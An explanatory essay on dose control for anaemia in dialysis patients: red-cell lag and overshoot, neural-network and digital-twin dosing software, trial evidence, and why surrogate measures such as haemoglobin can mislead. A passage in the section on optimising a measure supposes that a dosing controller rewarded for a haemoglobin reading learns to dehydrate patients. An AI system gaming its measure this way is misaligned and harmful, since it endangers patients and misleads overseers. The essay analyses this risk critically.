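Suppose every red cell lives for exactly 70 days and a patient's haemoglobin is steady at 10 g/dl. A higher dose then raises the production of red cells by a fraction g. If t is the number of days since the extra cells began to enter the blood, haemoglobin is

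Hb = 10 × (1 + g × t/70)

until day 70, when the extra cells start to die as fast as new ones arrive. A 20% rise in production will lift haemoglobin from 10 to 12 g/dl, but after 28 days it reads only 10.8. A doctor who was hoping for 12 may decide that the dose was too weak and raise production by another 20%. Production is then 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times the original, which leads to 14.4 g/dl.

The two weeks that new cells spend in the marrow make an early reading even more misleading. Four weeks after the dose change, the extra cells have been entering the blood for only two weeks, and haemoglobin is 10.4.

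Doctors can't quickly reverse an overshoot, because they have to wait for the surplus cells to die. Going back to the original dose would lower the patient's haemoglobin from 14.4 to 10 g/dl in 12 weeks. With one dose a fortnight, about six doses are still taking effect at any time. If the doctor stops the drug instead, haemoglobin may later fall too low, and the next correction may push it too high again. Doctors call this haemoglobin cycling.

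The lifespan of red cells also varies widely between dialysis patients. *Prediction of hemoglobin levels in individual hemodialysis patients* (Fuertinger, Kappel and colleagues, 2018) cites measurements in which the average ranged from 38 to 116 days. A patient whose haemoglobin is 10.8 g/dl after 28 days would go on to reach 11.1 if their red cells live for 40 days, and 13.1 if the cells live for 110. A protocol that applies the same rules to everyone's latest readings would treat both patients alike.

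### Doses tried out on a neural network

The Anemia Control Model comes from Fresenius Medical Care, a company that makes dialysis equipment and runs clinics. It relies on a neural network that learned from the records of many patients. Garbelli, Baro Salvador and colleagues (2024), in *Usage of the Anemia Control Model Is Associated with Reduced Hospitalization Risk*, describe how it arrives at a dose each month:

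1. The program collects the patient's haemoglobin readings from the past 120 days, drug and iron doses from the past 140 days, and other data such as weight, iron stores and markers of inflammation.
2. The network predicts how haemoglobin would change under a range of possible doses.
3. A second program scores each dose. It favours doses that should bring haemoglobin to the target without using much of the drug.
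4. The doctor sees the dose with the highest score and accepts or rejects it.

The forecast has to reach far enough ahead to cover the lag. In an earlier study, *Performance of a Predictive Model for Long-Term Hemoglobin Response* (2016), the system's developers, Barbieri, Bolzoni and colleagues, aimed to predict the response after three months.

The program makes no suggestion if the dose records contain errors or the patient has missed many treatments. This is a sensible precaution, but it means doctors get no help with some of the most difficult patients. Evidence about the program's suggestions also provides little information about these patients.

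### A model fitted to one patient

Fuertinger, Kappel and colleagues started from physiology instead. Their model follows red cells through five stages, four in the marrow and one in the blood. In each stage, u is the number of cells at time t that have reached maturity μ, and it changes according to

∂u/∂t + v ∂u/∂μ = (β − α)u.

Cells mature at speed v, multiply at rate β and die at rate α. The hormone and the drug change some of these rates. For example, a higher dose lets more early marrow cells survive.

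To turn this general model into a digital twin, a computer estimates five numbers for each patient: the lifespan of the red cells, the patient's own hormone level, the time the drug stays in the blood, and two measures of how strongly the marrow responds. It starts with trial values, simulates 150 days under the doses the patient actually received, and compares the result with the patient's readings. It then adjusts the values to make the squared differences as small as possible, and repeats the search from several starting points to avoid settling on a poor fit. In a test on 60 patients, with an average of 53 readings each, the fitted models had an average error of 3.6%.

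The readings must vary enough to distinguish the five numbers. Short-lived cells and a weak marrow both lower haemoglobin, but haemoglobin settles sooner after a change of dose if the cells are short-lived. A patient whose dose never changes therefore provides little evidence about which is the cause, just as fields that all received the same amount of fertiliser provide little evidence about the effect of other amounts.

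The researchers checked the twins by keeping the five numbers fixed and predicting later readings. The median error was 3.9% after 30 days, 4.4% after 60 and 4.2% after 90, although the number of patients with enough data fell from 60 to 39 and then to 22. At 10.5 g/dl, an error of 4.2% is 0.44 g/dl, almost the distance from the middle of a 10–11 range to its edge. The error was nearly as large during fitting, so much of it probably comes from day-to-day variation in the readings.

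The estimated cell lifespans averaged 73 days, the same as the average other researchers had measured in a different group of dialysis patients. This supports the model in general but doesn't show that any one patient's estimate is right, because nobody measured cell lifespans in these 60 patients directly.

### Planning ahead and using only the next dose

Model predictive control uses the twin to choose a dose. It simulates the coming weeks under different dosing plans, picks the plan with the lowest cost, and gives only the first dose in that plan. After the next reading, it plans again from scratch. In simplified form, the cost that Rogg and colleagues used is

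cost = a × (sum of squared doses) + b × (sum of squared distances from the target),

with an extra penalty for being off target at the end. For the patient whose haemoglobin reads 10.8 and is on its way to 12, the twin's forecast already shows the 12. A controller aiming for 10.5 would therefore cut the dose when the doctor in the example raised it.

The planning period matters as much here as the discount factor does for a crop policy. If the controller looked only ten days ahead, almost none of the cells produced by a new dose would reach the blood within that period. The dose would count against the plan and add almost no benefit, so the controller would give very little. Rogg and colleagues found that four weeks was long enough for doses that change daily, and used eight weeks for doses that change every four weeks.

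The weight on drug use also has to be chosen carefully, because one setting kept the first simulated patient within the target range but let the second fall below it. The experiments were otherwise an easy test, since they assumed a perfect model, perfect readings and a continuous-dosing pump that doesn't exist.

### When the patient changes

A twin describes the patient as they were when the readings were collected, so the program has to refit the twin as new readings arrive. Refitting works well if one of the five numbers has changed, but it can mislead if something else has happened.

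One of the 60 patients in the 2018 study by Fuertinger and colleagues, a 66-year-old man, bled from the gut for several days and then had a transfusion. His fitted model did not reproduce his haemoglobin during or after the bleed. When the researchers accounted for the lost and transfused cells, the simulation matched his readings without any change to the five numbers.

A program that has no record of a bleed might attribute the fall in haemoglobin to the wrong cause. Suppose a patient at 10.5 g/dl loses a fifth of their red cells and drops to 8.4. If the cells live for 70 days, the existing dose will bring haemoglobin back to 10.5 within ten weeks. But the program may instead estimate that the cells now live for only 56 days, and recommend a dose that raises production by 25%. Haemoglobin would then rise to 13.1.

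Rogg and colleagues simulated sudden bleeds that took haemoglobin down to 7.5 g/dl. The controller detected the loss from the next reading and gave the largest dose allowed. In one patient, raising the maximum dose shortened the recovery from about 36 days to 25. In another, it saved little time and made the overshoot worse, because that patient's own hormone level was already high. The controller also had each simulated patient's exact cell lifespan, so it could not misattribute a bleed to a shorter lifespan.

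Inflammation is harder to spot because it can weaken the marrow without causing a sudden loss of cells. Suppose an infection cuts red-cell production by 20% in a patient whose haemoglobin is 10 g/dl. Four weeks later, haemoglobin has fallen to 9.6, a 4% drop that is no larger than the twin's usual error. After six weeks it is 9.2, and the drop is large enough to notice. If the program then raises the dose and the infection clears, the patient's haemoglobin may rise above the target.

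The Anemia Control Model receives C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, so it could react before haemoglobin falls. The physiological model in the 2018 study doesn't use this marker and can only adjust its marrow numbers after haemoglobin has fallen. A clinic using a model like this could add a simple rule that a doctor must review the dose whenever C-reactive protein jumps.

The program also needs to know which doses the patient received. *Individualized anemia management in a dialysis facility* (Gaweda, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) describes another predictive controller, the Smart Anemia Manager, at a clinic in Louisville, Kentucky. It uses the average dose received, whereas the clinic's old protocol used the dose prescribed. Patients there missed about 11% of their scheduled doses, so the two could differ considerably.

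Over 42 months at the Louisville clinic, the average dose rose by 60% while average haemoglobin stayed close to 10 g/dl. The patients had become more resistant to the drug, and the controller had compensated. An overseer would need to watch the dose as well as haemoglobin to notice this.

### The randomised pilot

Fuertinger, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Individualized Anemia Therapy on Hemoglobin Stability*, tested the fitted model and predictive controller on real patients. They randomly assigned 96 people at five US dialysis clinics to two groups for 26 weeks. In one group, the software recommended a dose every fortnight. In the other, the clinics used their usual written protocol, which bases the dose on the latest haemoglobin level and trend. The haemoglobin target was 10 to 11 g/dl in both groups, and clinic staff reviewed the recommendations for each.

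| Result | Software | Usual protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the target range (median patient) | 47% | 38% |
| Patients with fluctuating haemoglobin | 45% | 82% |
| Standard deviation of a patient's readings (median) | 0.7 g/dl | 0.9 g/dl |
| Drug dose per 30 days (median) | 69 µg | 91 µg |

Before the trial, the groups had 36% and 38% of readings in range. With weekly readings, the improvement put a typical patient in range for about 12 of the 26 weeks instead of 10. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 3 to 16 percentage points.

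More than half of the readings missed the target even with the software, which is unsurprising for such a narrow range. If readings follow a bell curve around 10.5 g/dl with a standard deviation of 0.7, only 52% will fall between 10 and 11. For 80% to fall in that range, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.39.

The trial accepted only patients whose haemoglobin had been fluctuating, and some of them would have become steadier anyway. In the comparison group, 18% no longer met the definition during the trial, so the software's effect is the difference between 45% and 82%. That effect may be smaller in patients who are already stable.

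The trial may also have underestimated the software's effect. For roughly the first 12 weeks, patients still had red cells produced under their earlier doses, so nearly half the readings partly reflected decisions made before the trial. Excluding those weeks would be a fairer way to assess a controller with this lag, provided the researchers decided to exclude them before seeing the results.

It is less certain that the software reduced drug use. The difference in median dose could be due to chance (p = 0.06), though it was clearer after allowing for body weight (p = 0.02). The software group also had slightly lower average haemoglobin, which takes less of the drug to maintain, and a smaller share of its patients had diabetes (45% compared with 68%).

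The trial was too small to show whether patients lived longer or had fewer heart problems. All the clinics measured haemoglobin weekly and had sensors that monitored the blood during dialysis. A clinic that takes one reading a month would have much less data for fitting a model of each patient.

### What 31 overrides can show

Clinicians overrode 31 of the software's 561 recommendations, or 5.5%. Logistical problems prevented staff from following another six. The results therefore come mostly from the software's doses. The low override rate also suggests that the recommendations rarely alarmed clinicians.

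It doesn't show that the recommendations were right, or that clinicians would have noticed bad ones. Suppose 28 of the 561 were bad. Careful reviewers might have rejected all 28, along with three good ones. Reviewers who rejected recommendations at random would have rejected one or two of the 28 and about 29 good ones. The number of overrides would have been 31 in both cases.

Clinicians couldn't see the later haemoglobin readings when they approved a dose, and a number already on the screen is easy to accept. The published article also gives no override rate for the usual protocol. If staff also rejected 5% of that protocol's recommendations, the software's override rate would mostly reflect the habits of these clinics.

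A clinic could test its reviewers more directly by taking old cases, changing some of the recommended doses to dangerous ones, and counting how many the reviewers catch. It could also ask reviewers to write down their own dose before they see the software's. If the two doses often differed widely and the reviewers still accepted the software's, that would suggest they were deferring to it.

In Louisville, Gaweda and colleagues chose not to record departures from the software's advice, to avoid changing the clinic's routine, so nobody can now tell how much of the clinic's result was due to the program.

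### Fewer hospital admissions in a matched cohort

Garbelli and colleagues looked for an effect on patients' health by comparing records from Fresenius clinics in ten European countries. They matched 1,952 patients treated according to the Anemia Control Model with the same number from clinics that did not use it. Over the following year, patients had 74.3 hospital admissions per 100 person-years with the model and 86.7 without it. Survival did not differ significantly.

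The model's group included only patients whose doctors had accepted more than 65% of its suggestions. Doctors may reject more suggestions for patients who look unwell, and those patients are also more likely to go to hospital. Suppose the model has no effect, and a clinic has 60 stable patients, who average 60 admissions per 100 person-years, and 40 unstable patients, who average 120. The clinic's overall rate is 84. If doctors accept more than 65% of suggestions only for the stable patients, the model's group will have a rate of 60 and look much healthier than patients elsewhere.

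The researchers tried to correct for this by estimating how likely doctors were to accept suggestions for each patient, given the patient's age, illnesses and test results. They then matched patients with similar estimates. But they had calculated these estimates by comparing patients within the clinics that used the software. Matching on them does not necessarily remove differences between those clinics and the others, and large differences remained:

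| After matching | Anemia Control Model | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients receiving haemodiafiltration | 74.6% | 19.5% |
| Average dialysis dose (Kt/V) | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Patients with an arteriovenous fistula | 78.4% | 65.8% |
| Average age | 67.6 | 63.3 |

Haemodiafiltration is a form of dialysis that removes more waste from the blood, and some studies have linked it to fewer admissions. A fistula, a surgical connection between an artery and a vein, causes fewer complications than a catheter. When the researchers adjusted for the dialysis dose, admissions were still 12% lower with the software. They could not adjust for haemodiafiltration because the clinics that used it were so often those that used the software. They acknowledge that haemodiafiltration may have affected the result.

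A better comparison would include every eligible patient in the clinics that adopted the software, whether or not their doctors followed its suggestions. Better still, the company could introduce the software in randomly chosen clinics first and in the rest a year later.

The survival result is too imprecise to settle much. The hazard ratio, which compares the two death rates, was 0.93, or 7% lower with the software. A standard formula gives the number of deaths a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio HR:

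deaths = 4(1.96 + 0.84)²/(ln HR)².

This study had 385 deaths, enough to reliably detect only a reduction of about 25%. Detecting a 7% reduction would take about 6,000 deaths.

### The manufacturer's part in the evidence

The cohort study lists only Fresenius affiliations. The randomised pilot lists affiliations with Fresenius companies, the Renal Research Institute (which Fresenius owns) and one medical school. Fresenius also ran every clinic in both studies.

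The company can gain from lower drug use as well as from selling software. Gandjour, Kendzia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Health-economic evaluation of a novel personalized digital avatar-based anemia management software* that Medicare, the US public insurer, pays dialysis clinics a fixed amount that includes the cost of these drugs, so a clinic that uses less keeps the saving. They estimate that the software from the pilot, now called Anemia inSights, would earn a clinic $218 per patient a year after costs.

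None of this makes the pilot's results wrong. The researchers assigned patients at random, and laboratories measured the haemoglobin, so wishful thinking had little chance to affect the main result. The cohort study is more vulnerable to it because its researchers had to choose which patients to include and how to match them. An independent trial in another company's clinics, against that company's own protocol, would be the most useful new evidence.

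### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No newer randomised trial of an anaemia dosing system seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Recent work has instead used the earlier results to predict long-term benefits.

Gandjour, Kendzia and colleagues predict that Anemia inSights would reduce the death rate by 1.7% and prevent 13 hospital admissions per 100 patients a year. They based these figures on other studies of how unstable haemoglobin relates to deaths and admissions. By the formula above, a trial would need more than 100,000 deaths to detect a 1.7% reduction, so it is very unlikely that anyone will confirm the predicted reduction directly.

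Gandjour, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Health-economic evaluation of an AI-powered decision support system for anemia management*, value the Anemia Control Model at €38,423 per patient over a lifetime. In their main calculation, they assume that the software caused the difference in admissions between its patients and the matched cohort, and that this effect lasts for life. If haemodiafiltration or the selection of patients caused part of that difference, the estimate is too high.

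Researchers have also tried language models. Arriola-Montenegro, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2025), in *A deterministic large language model (LLM) framework*, had one recommend drug and iron doses for simulated patients. With a loosely worded prompt, its recommendations followed the hospital's protocol in 96 of 300 cases. Some errors were dangerous, such as continuing the drug when haemoglobin was above 12.5 g/dl. After the researchers wrote the protocol's rules into the prompt and restricted the possible answers, the recommendations followed the protocol in all 300 new cases.

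That result shows that the language model followed a protocol, which ordinary software could also do. It doesn't show what would happen to a patient's haemoglobin, which will still overshoot if the protocol ignores differences in cell lifespan, even when the model follows it perfectly.

Other researchers are also combining patient models with predictive control for illnesses that progress faster. *EHR-MPC* (2026) uses this approach to plan treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with a model trained on intensive-care records.

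### A diabetes simulator in place of animal trials

Regulators have accepted simulated patients as evidence before, for a more limited purpose. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a type 1 diabetes simulator from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova as a substitute for animal trials of programs that read a glucose sensor and adjust an insulin pump. The simulator contained 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) and also simulated errors in the sensor and pump.

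Developers whose programs passed the simulator could skip animal tests, but they still had to test the programs on people. The version accepted in 2008 left out exercise, illness and stress, and each virtual patient responded to insulin in the same way all day. The virtual patients represented the range of people with diabetes, and none was a model of a particular person.

Small human trials could expose some of these gaps quickly because insulin acts within hours and a sensor measures glucose every few minutes. A similar simulator for anaemia could screen out controllers that overshoot or respond badly to a bleed, but a human trial would then take about three months to show the full effect of one dose change.

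## Early measures that improved while patients did worse

The anaemia pilot evaluated its dosing software by how often haemoglobin stayed in range, because a trial of survival would have needed many more patients. Overseers of slow processes often use an early measure like this in place of the final outcome. In several large drug trials, the treatment improved the early measure but treated patients had more deaths, strokes or heart problems, even though patients with better readings usually do better.

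### Heart-rhythm drugs

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. The extra beats were a plausible cause of these deaths because, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains, an extra beat can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. A drug that suppressed the extra beats therefore looked likely to save lives.

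The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress arrhythmia reduce deaths. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and recorded their heartbeats. A drug suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 of them, and only these patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Everyone in the main trial had therefore done well on the early measure. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The organisers stopped the trial of both drugs.

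An individual doctor would probably not have noticed the extra deaths. Among 20 such patients, one would expect about 1.5 deaths in ten months with the drugs and 0.6 without them. Meanwhile, the recordings would have shown improvement in almost every patient.

The usual explanation is that these drugs slow the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. In muscle that is short of blood, a slowed signal can loop back on itself and start a dangerous rhythm. A drug can therefore remove many harmless extra beats and still occasionally cause a fatal rhythm.

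Another type of drug had the same problem. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* describes a later trial of d-sotalol, which acts on a different channel in heart cells. In similar patients, 5.0% died with the drug and 3.1% with a placebo. Yet beta-blockers, which also prevent arrhythmias, reduce deaths in heart failure. An overseer can't tell whether a drug will save lives from knowing only that it steadies the heartbeat.

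After CAST, doctors avoided flecainide in almost anyone with a damaged heart. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, argue that this went too far. Nearly four in five CAST patients had joined within 30 days of a heart attack, and about a third had received no treatment to restore blood flow to the heart. In several newer studies, selected patients with stable disease did not die more often on flecainide. Those studies were observational, so doctors may have given the drug to their healthier patients. In the largest of them, patients with obstructed arteries did worse on flecainide's class of drugs than on sotalol.

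### Higher haemoglobin targets

Kidney patients with higher haemoglobin tend to live longer, so doctors expected that raising it towards normal would help. Four trials tested this. The figures below come from *Normal vs. Low Hematocrit Values in Patients with Cardiac Disease* (1998) for the first trial and *Erythropoiesis-stimulating agent dosing, haemoglobin and ferritin levels in UK haemodialysis patients 2005–13* for the others. The stroke counts come from HealthDay's *Benefits, Risks of Darbepoetin Alfa in Diabetes Assessed*. Haematocrit is the share of blood volume made up of red cells.

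| Trial | Patients | Higher and lower targets | Result with the higher target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Hematocrit, 1998 | 1,233 on dialysis, with heart disease | Haematocrit of 42% and 30% | Death rates 7% higher after one and two years |
| CHOIR, 2006 | 1,432 not on dialysis | 13.5 and 11.3 g/dl | Death, heart attack, stroke or admission for heart failure 34% more frequent |
| CREATE, 2006 | 603 not on dialysis | 13–15 and 10.5–11.5 g/dl | No reduction in cardiovascular events |
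| TREAT, 2009 | 4,038 with diabetes, not on dialysis | About 13 g/dl, and a placebo with the drug only below 9 | Deaths and cardiovascular events similar, but 101 strokes compared with 53 |

CHOIR's organisers had planned the trial to detect a 25% reduction in these events, according to *An Update on the Controversies in Anemia Management in Chronic Kidney Disease*.

The evidence of harm is uneven. The 95% confidence interval for CHOIR's 34% increase runs from 3% to 74%. *Time-updated patterns of hemoglobin and hematocrit and the risk of CKD progression* notes that patients in CHOIR's higher-target group also had more severe heart failure at the start. The pooled analysis in the *Renal association clinical practice guideline on Anaemia of Chronic Kidney Disease* found no significant difference in deaths, but it did find more cardiovascular events among patients who were not on dialysis. The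 increase in strokes in TREAT is harder to dismiss, because even the lower end of its confidence interval is 38%.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Anemia in Chronic Kidney Disease* lists as possible causes underlying inflammation and high doses of the drug, which may have effects beyond the blood. These trials can't easily separate the effect of higher haemoglobin from that of the drug, because patients with a higher target also received more of the drug. Patients whose marrow responds poorly also need a larger dose to reach the same target, so the sickest patients may receive the most drug.

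UK guidelines lowered the haemoglobin target to 10–12 g/dl after the trials. *Evaluating Darbepoetin Treatment Strategies for Managing Anaemia in Haemodialysis Patients* used UK health records to estimate the effect of different target ranges over eight months. It found no sign of more deaths with a range of 10.5–12.5 than with 9.5–11.5, but a possible increase with 12.5–14.5. A rise of 1 g/dl may therefore help or harm a patient, depending on the starting level. Software that aims for 10–11 stays well below the targets that did harm, but this doesn't show that more time in range prolongs life.

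### Intensive blood-sugar control

Doctors monitor diabetes with HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. An earlier British study had suggested that any reduction in HbA1c would lower the risk of complications, and that the risk was lowest below 6%. *The glucose triad and its role in comprehensive glycaemic control* describes the resulting approach as "the lower, the better".

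The ACCORD trial assigned 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease to intensive treatment, which aimed for an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) below 6%, or to standard treatment, which aimed for 7.0–7.9%. According to *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk*, HbA1c in the intensive group fell from 8.3% to 6.4%. But 257 patients in that group (about 5%) died, compared with 203 (about 4%) in the other. The organisers ended intensive treatment after about three and a half years, well ahead of schedule.

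Dangerously low blood sugar is an obvious possible cause of the excess deaths, because it was more common with intensive treatment. However, patients in both groups were more likely to die if they had a severe episode, so the episodes may have been partly a sign of frailty. *Association of Longitudinal Values of Glycated Hemoglobin With Cardiovascular Events* calls the deaths unexplained and mentions weight gain and combinations of drugs as other possible causes.

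One reanalysis, *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, reaches the opposite conclusion after adjusting for patients who switched treatment during the trial. This adjustment estimates what would have happened if patients had kept to their treatment. An overseer deciding whether to adopt the lower target needs the unadjusted comparison, because patients will switch in ordinary practice too.

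HbA1c was a better guide to small-blood-vessel damage, which can harm the eyes, kidneys and nerves. *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality* reports that intensive treatment reduced this damage in ACCORD and two similar trials. Anyone proposing an early measure should therefore name the outcome it is supposed to predict.

### What makes a measure a valid substitute

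In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a test for early measures. The treatment must affect both the measure and the outcome, and the measure must predict the outcome. The most demanding condition is that the measure must account for the treatment's whole effect:

P(outcome | measure, treatment) = P(outcome | measure).

In other words, two patients with the same reading must face the same risk, whether or not they received the treatment. (In practice, researchers also adjust for age and other characteristics from before treatment.)

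Suppose a drug reduces the share of patients with arrhythmia from 40% to 10%. In old records, 10% of patients with arrhythmia die, compared with 2% of those without it. An overseer would predict that deaths will fall from

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2% to 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%.

But suppose the drug also adds 4 percentage points to everyone's risk of death by some other route. Deaths will then rise to 6.8%.

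| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with arrhythmia | 40% | 10% |
| Risk of death with arrhythmia | 10% | 14% |
| Risk of death without arrhythmia | 2% | 6% |
| Overall risk of death | 5.2% | 6.8% |

In both columns, patients with arrhythmia are 8 points more likely to die. The correlation is just as strong with the harmful drug as without it, so an overseer can't use the correlation to detect the harm. The harm is visible in the third row, where patients without arrhythmia have a 6% risk of death with the drug and a 2% risk without it, which violates Prentice's condition. Discovering this requires a trial long enough to count the deaths.

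The average reading can also mislead if the treatment affects people differently. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a case from online services. Suppose a change to a video site adds ten minutes of daily viewing for the 80% of customers who are loyal and removes five minutes for the 20% who are close to cancelling. Average viewing rises by seven minutes, yet more customers may leave, an outcome statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

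It therefore matters whether the evidence for a measure comes from comparing patients or comparing trials. A patient-level association means that patients with better readings do better. A trial-level association means that treatments with a larger effect on the reading also have a larger effect on the outcome, and this is closer to what an overseer needs to know. To estimate it, researchers plot each past trial as one point and fit a line:

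effect on outcome = a + b × effect on measure.

If a is far from zero, treatments are affecting the outcome in some way the measure doesn't capture. If the points are widely scattered, the measure is a poor predictor of any single treatment's effect on the outcome.

Even a neat line can be due to chance. Suppose researchers plot twenty trials of drugs that do nothing. In some, the drug group will happen to contain healthier patients, who have better readings and live longer, so the points will slope upwards. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes one remedy, which is to divide each trial's participants randomly into two halves. Researchers then estimate the effect on the early measure from one half and the effect on the outcome from the other, so a lucky allocation in one half won't influence both estimates.

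### Several measures combined into one forecast

One measure rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a forecast of the late outcome. They use an experiment whose outcome has not arrived, together with a separate set of records that contain both the early measures and the outcome. The method has three steps:

1. Use the records to fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the early measures and background characteristics. The prediction is the surrogate index.
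2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Compare the average index of the treated and untreated groups.

If the formula is a straight line, the forecast effect is

γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …,

where each Δ is the treatment's effect on one early measure and each γ is that measure's weight in the formula. For instance, past wheat harvests might show 0.004 tonnes more grain per hectare for every extra shoot per square metre in April, and 0.05 tonnes for every extra point of leaf greenness in May. A controller that adds 50 shoots and 4 points of greenness would have a forecast gain of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 tonnes.

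The forecast is correct only under three assumptions. The treated and untreated groups must be alike at the start, which random assignment ensures. The early measures must together meet Prentice's condition, which Athey and colleagues call surrogacy. And the same early readings must predict the same average outcome in the experiment as in the records, which they call comparability. In the wheat example, surrogacy would fail if the controller also encouraged mildew in July, and comparability might fail if the records came from wetter years.

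Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job-training programme for welfare recipients, whose organisers had assigned people at random and followed them for nine years. In Riverside, the programme raised average employment over those 36 quarters by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers hid Riverside's later results, built the index from three other places' records, and used it to try to forecast this figure.

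| Quarters of Riverside data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index forecast (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After a year and a half, the index was close to the true figure, while the average effect up to then was nearly twice as large. The programme's effect faded with time, and the index accounted for this because early employment only partly predicted later employment in the records.

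This was a fairly favourable test because the outcome was average employment over nine years, and the first six quarters made up a sixth of it. A wheat grower's measurements in May include none of the harvest.

Athey and colleagues also used the hidden data to check the assumptions. With six quarters of data, surrogacy passed, but comparability failed. People in Riverside had average employment about 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same early records. The forecast was probably still accurate because an index that is 1.1 points too high for everyone adds the same error to both groups' averages, and subtracting one average from the other removes it. The error would not have cancelled if the index had been wrong mainly for people who found work early, because the programme increased their number.

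The forecast depended heavily on its assumptions. Without the assumption of surrogacy, the same six quarters of data were consistent with any effect from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of indices that have correctly forecast the results of several past experiments, which would give an overseer some reason to trust the next forecast.

### When a controller optimises the measure

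A measure that worked well can fail once somebody optimises for it. Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertisements. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. An advertiser who starts maximising clicks may switch to clickbait, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in buying. Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar risk when a company judges changes by how many users are active after seven days. A team could improve that figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days.

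A medical controller could find such shortcuts without any intention to cheat. A program might control both the dose of the anaemia drug and the amount of water that dialysis removes. A patient with 5 litres of blood and 500 grams of haemoglobin has a haemoglobin reading of 10 g/dl. If the machine removes half a litre of water from the blood, the reading rises to 11.1, although the patient has no more haemoglobin. A program rewarded for reaching 11 could therefore learn to dehydrate patients. Old records might contain no warning of this, because doctors had never removed water to improve a haemoglobin reading.

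A controller may also push the measure beyond the range anyone has tested. If most past patients had haemoglobin between 9 and 12 g/dl, a formula fitted to their records may predict even better survival at 14, but only by extrapolating. The overseer can limit this risk by keeping the controller within the range the records cover.

Successful control also removes information from the measure. If every patient receives the same dose, those with healthy marrow will have high haemoglobin and those with inflammation will have low haemoglobin, so the reading partly indicates how ill a patient is. If a controller instead adjusts the doses until every patient's haemoglobin is 11, the reading no longer distinguishes healthy patients from sick ones, but the dose does. The overseer of any controller that holds a reading steady should therefore track how much intervention that takes, such as the rising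 doses in Louisville.

The choice of measure can also determine whether optimisation achieves anything. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared policies for targeting customers by revenue over 18 months. Policies trained to maximise revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues report that a policy trained on a surrogate index performed similarly to one trained on the actual 18-month revenue, but they caution that the comparison had little statistical power.

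An overseer can make shortcuts easier to detect by withholding some measures from the controller, as the greenhouse organisers did with their fruit samples. If the measure the controller optimises improves and the withheld ones don't, somebody should investigate before the outcome arrives.

### When an early measure is worth using

The case for early measures is mostly about time and numbers. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of patients per group as

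n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)².

For the drug in the worked example, 29 patients per group are enough to show that arrhythmia falls from 40% to 10%. Showing that deaths rise from 5.2% to 6.8% takes about 3,450 per group. In the smaller trial, the expected number of deaths is 1.5 without the drug and 2 with it, so the trial could show the benefit but would provide almost no evidence of the harm.

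If the drug works, waiting for the larger trial also means that some patients die who could have been saved. Suppose the drug either prevents 24 deaths per 1,000 patients, as the early measure predicts, or causes 16. Approving it immediately then saves lives on average if the prediction has more than a 40% chance of being right, since 16/(24 + 16) = 40%. This calculation leaves out approving the drug for some patients while a trial continues, which is often better than either extreme.

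The answer therefore depends on how often early measures correctly predict the direction of later results. Online companies have some of the most extensive evidence, because the largest run more than 10,000 experiments a year. Sigerson and colleagues brought together 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that early effects rarely reverse. In 200 experiments at Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) concludes that faster testing was worth the lost reliability.

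A 95% agreement rate can be less impressive than it sounds, because if 90% of proposed changes deserve rejection, a company could reach 90% agreement by rejecting everything. When Facebook removed some of its penalties for clickbait and similar content for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

Online experiments have another advantage over medicine and farming, which is that the early measure is often the outcome itself over a shorter period, such as visits this week in place of visits over six months. Sigerson and colleagues found that this simple substitute is often hard to improve on. An overseer needs more evidence before using haemoglobin in place of survival, or leaf colour in place of grain, because these early measures are different kinds of things from the outcomes.

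Some medical measures have proved reliable over time. In the British diabetes study that had encouraged lower HbA1c targets, newly diagnosed patients had less small-vessel damage with intensive treatment. Years after the trial ended, they also had fewer heart attacks and other large-vessel problems. ACCORD's patients had lived with diabetes for much longer, which may explain why HbA1c was a worse guide to their outcomes.

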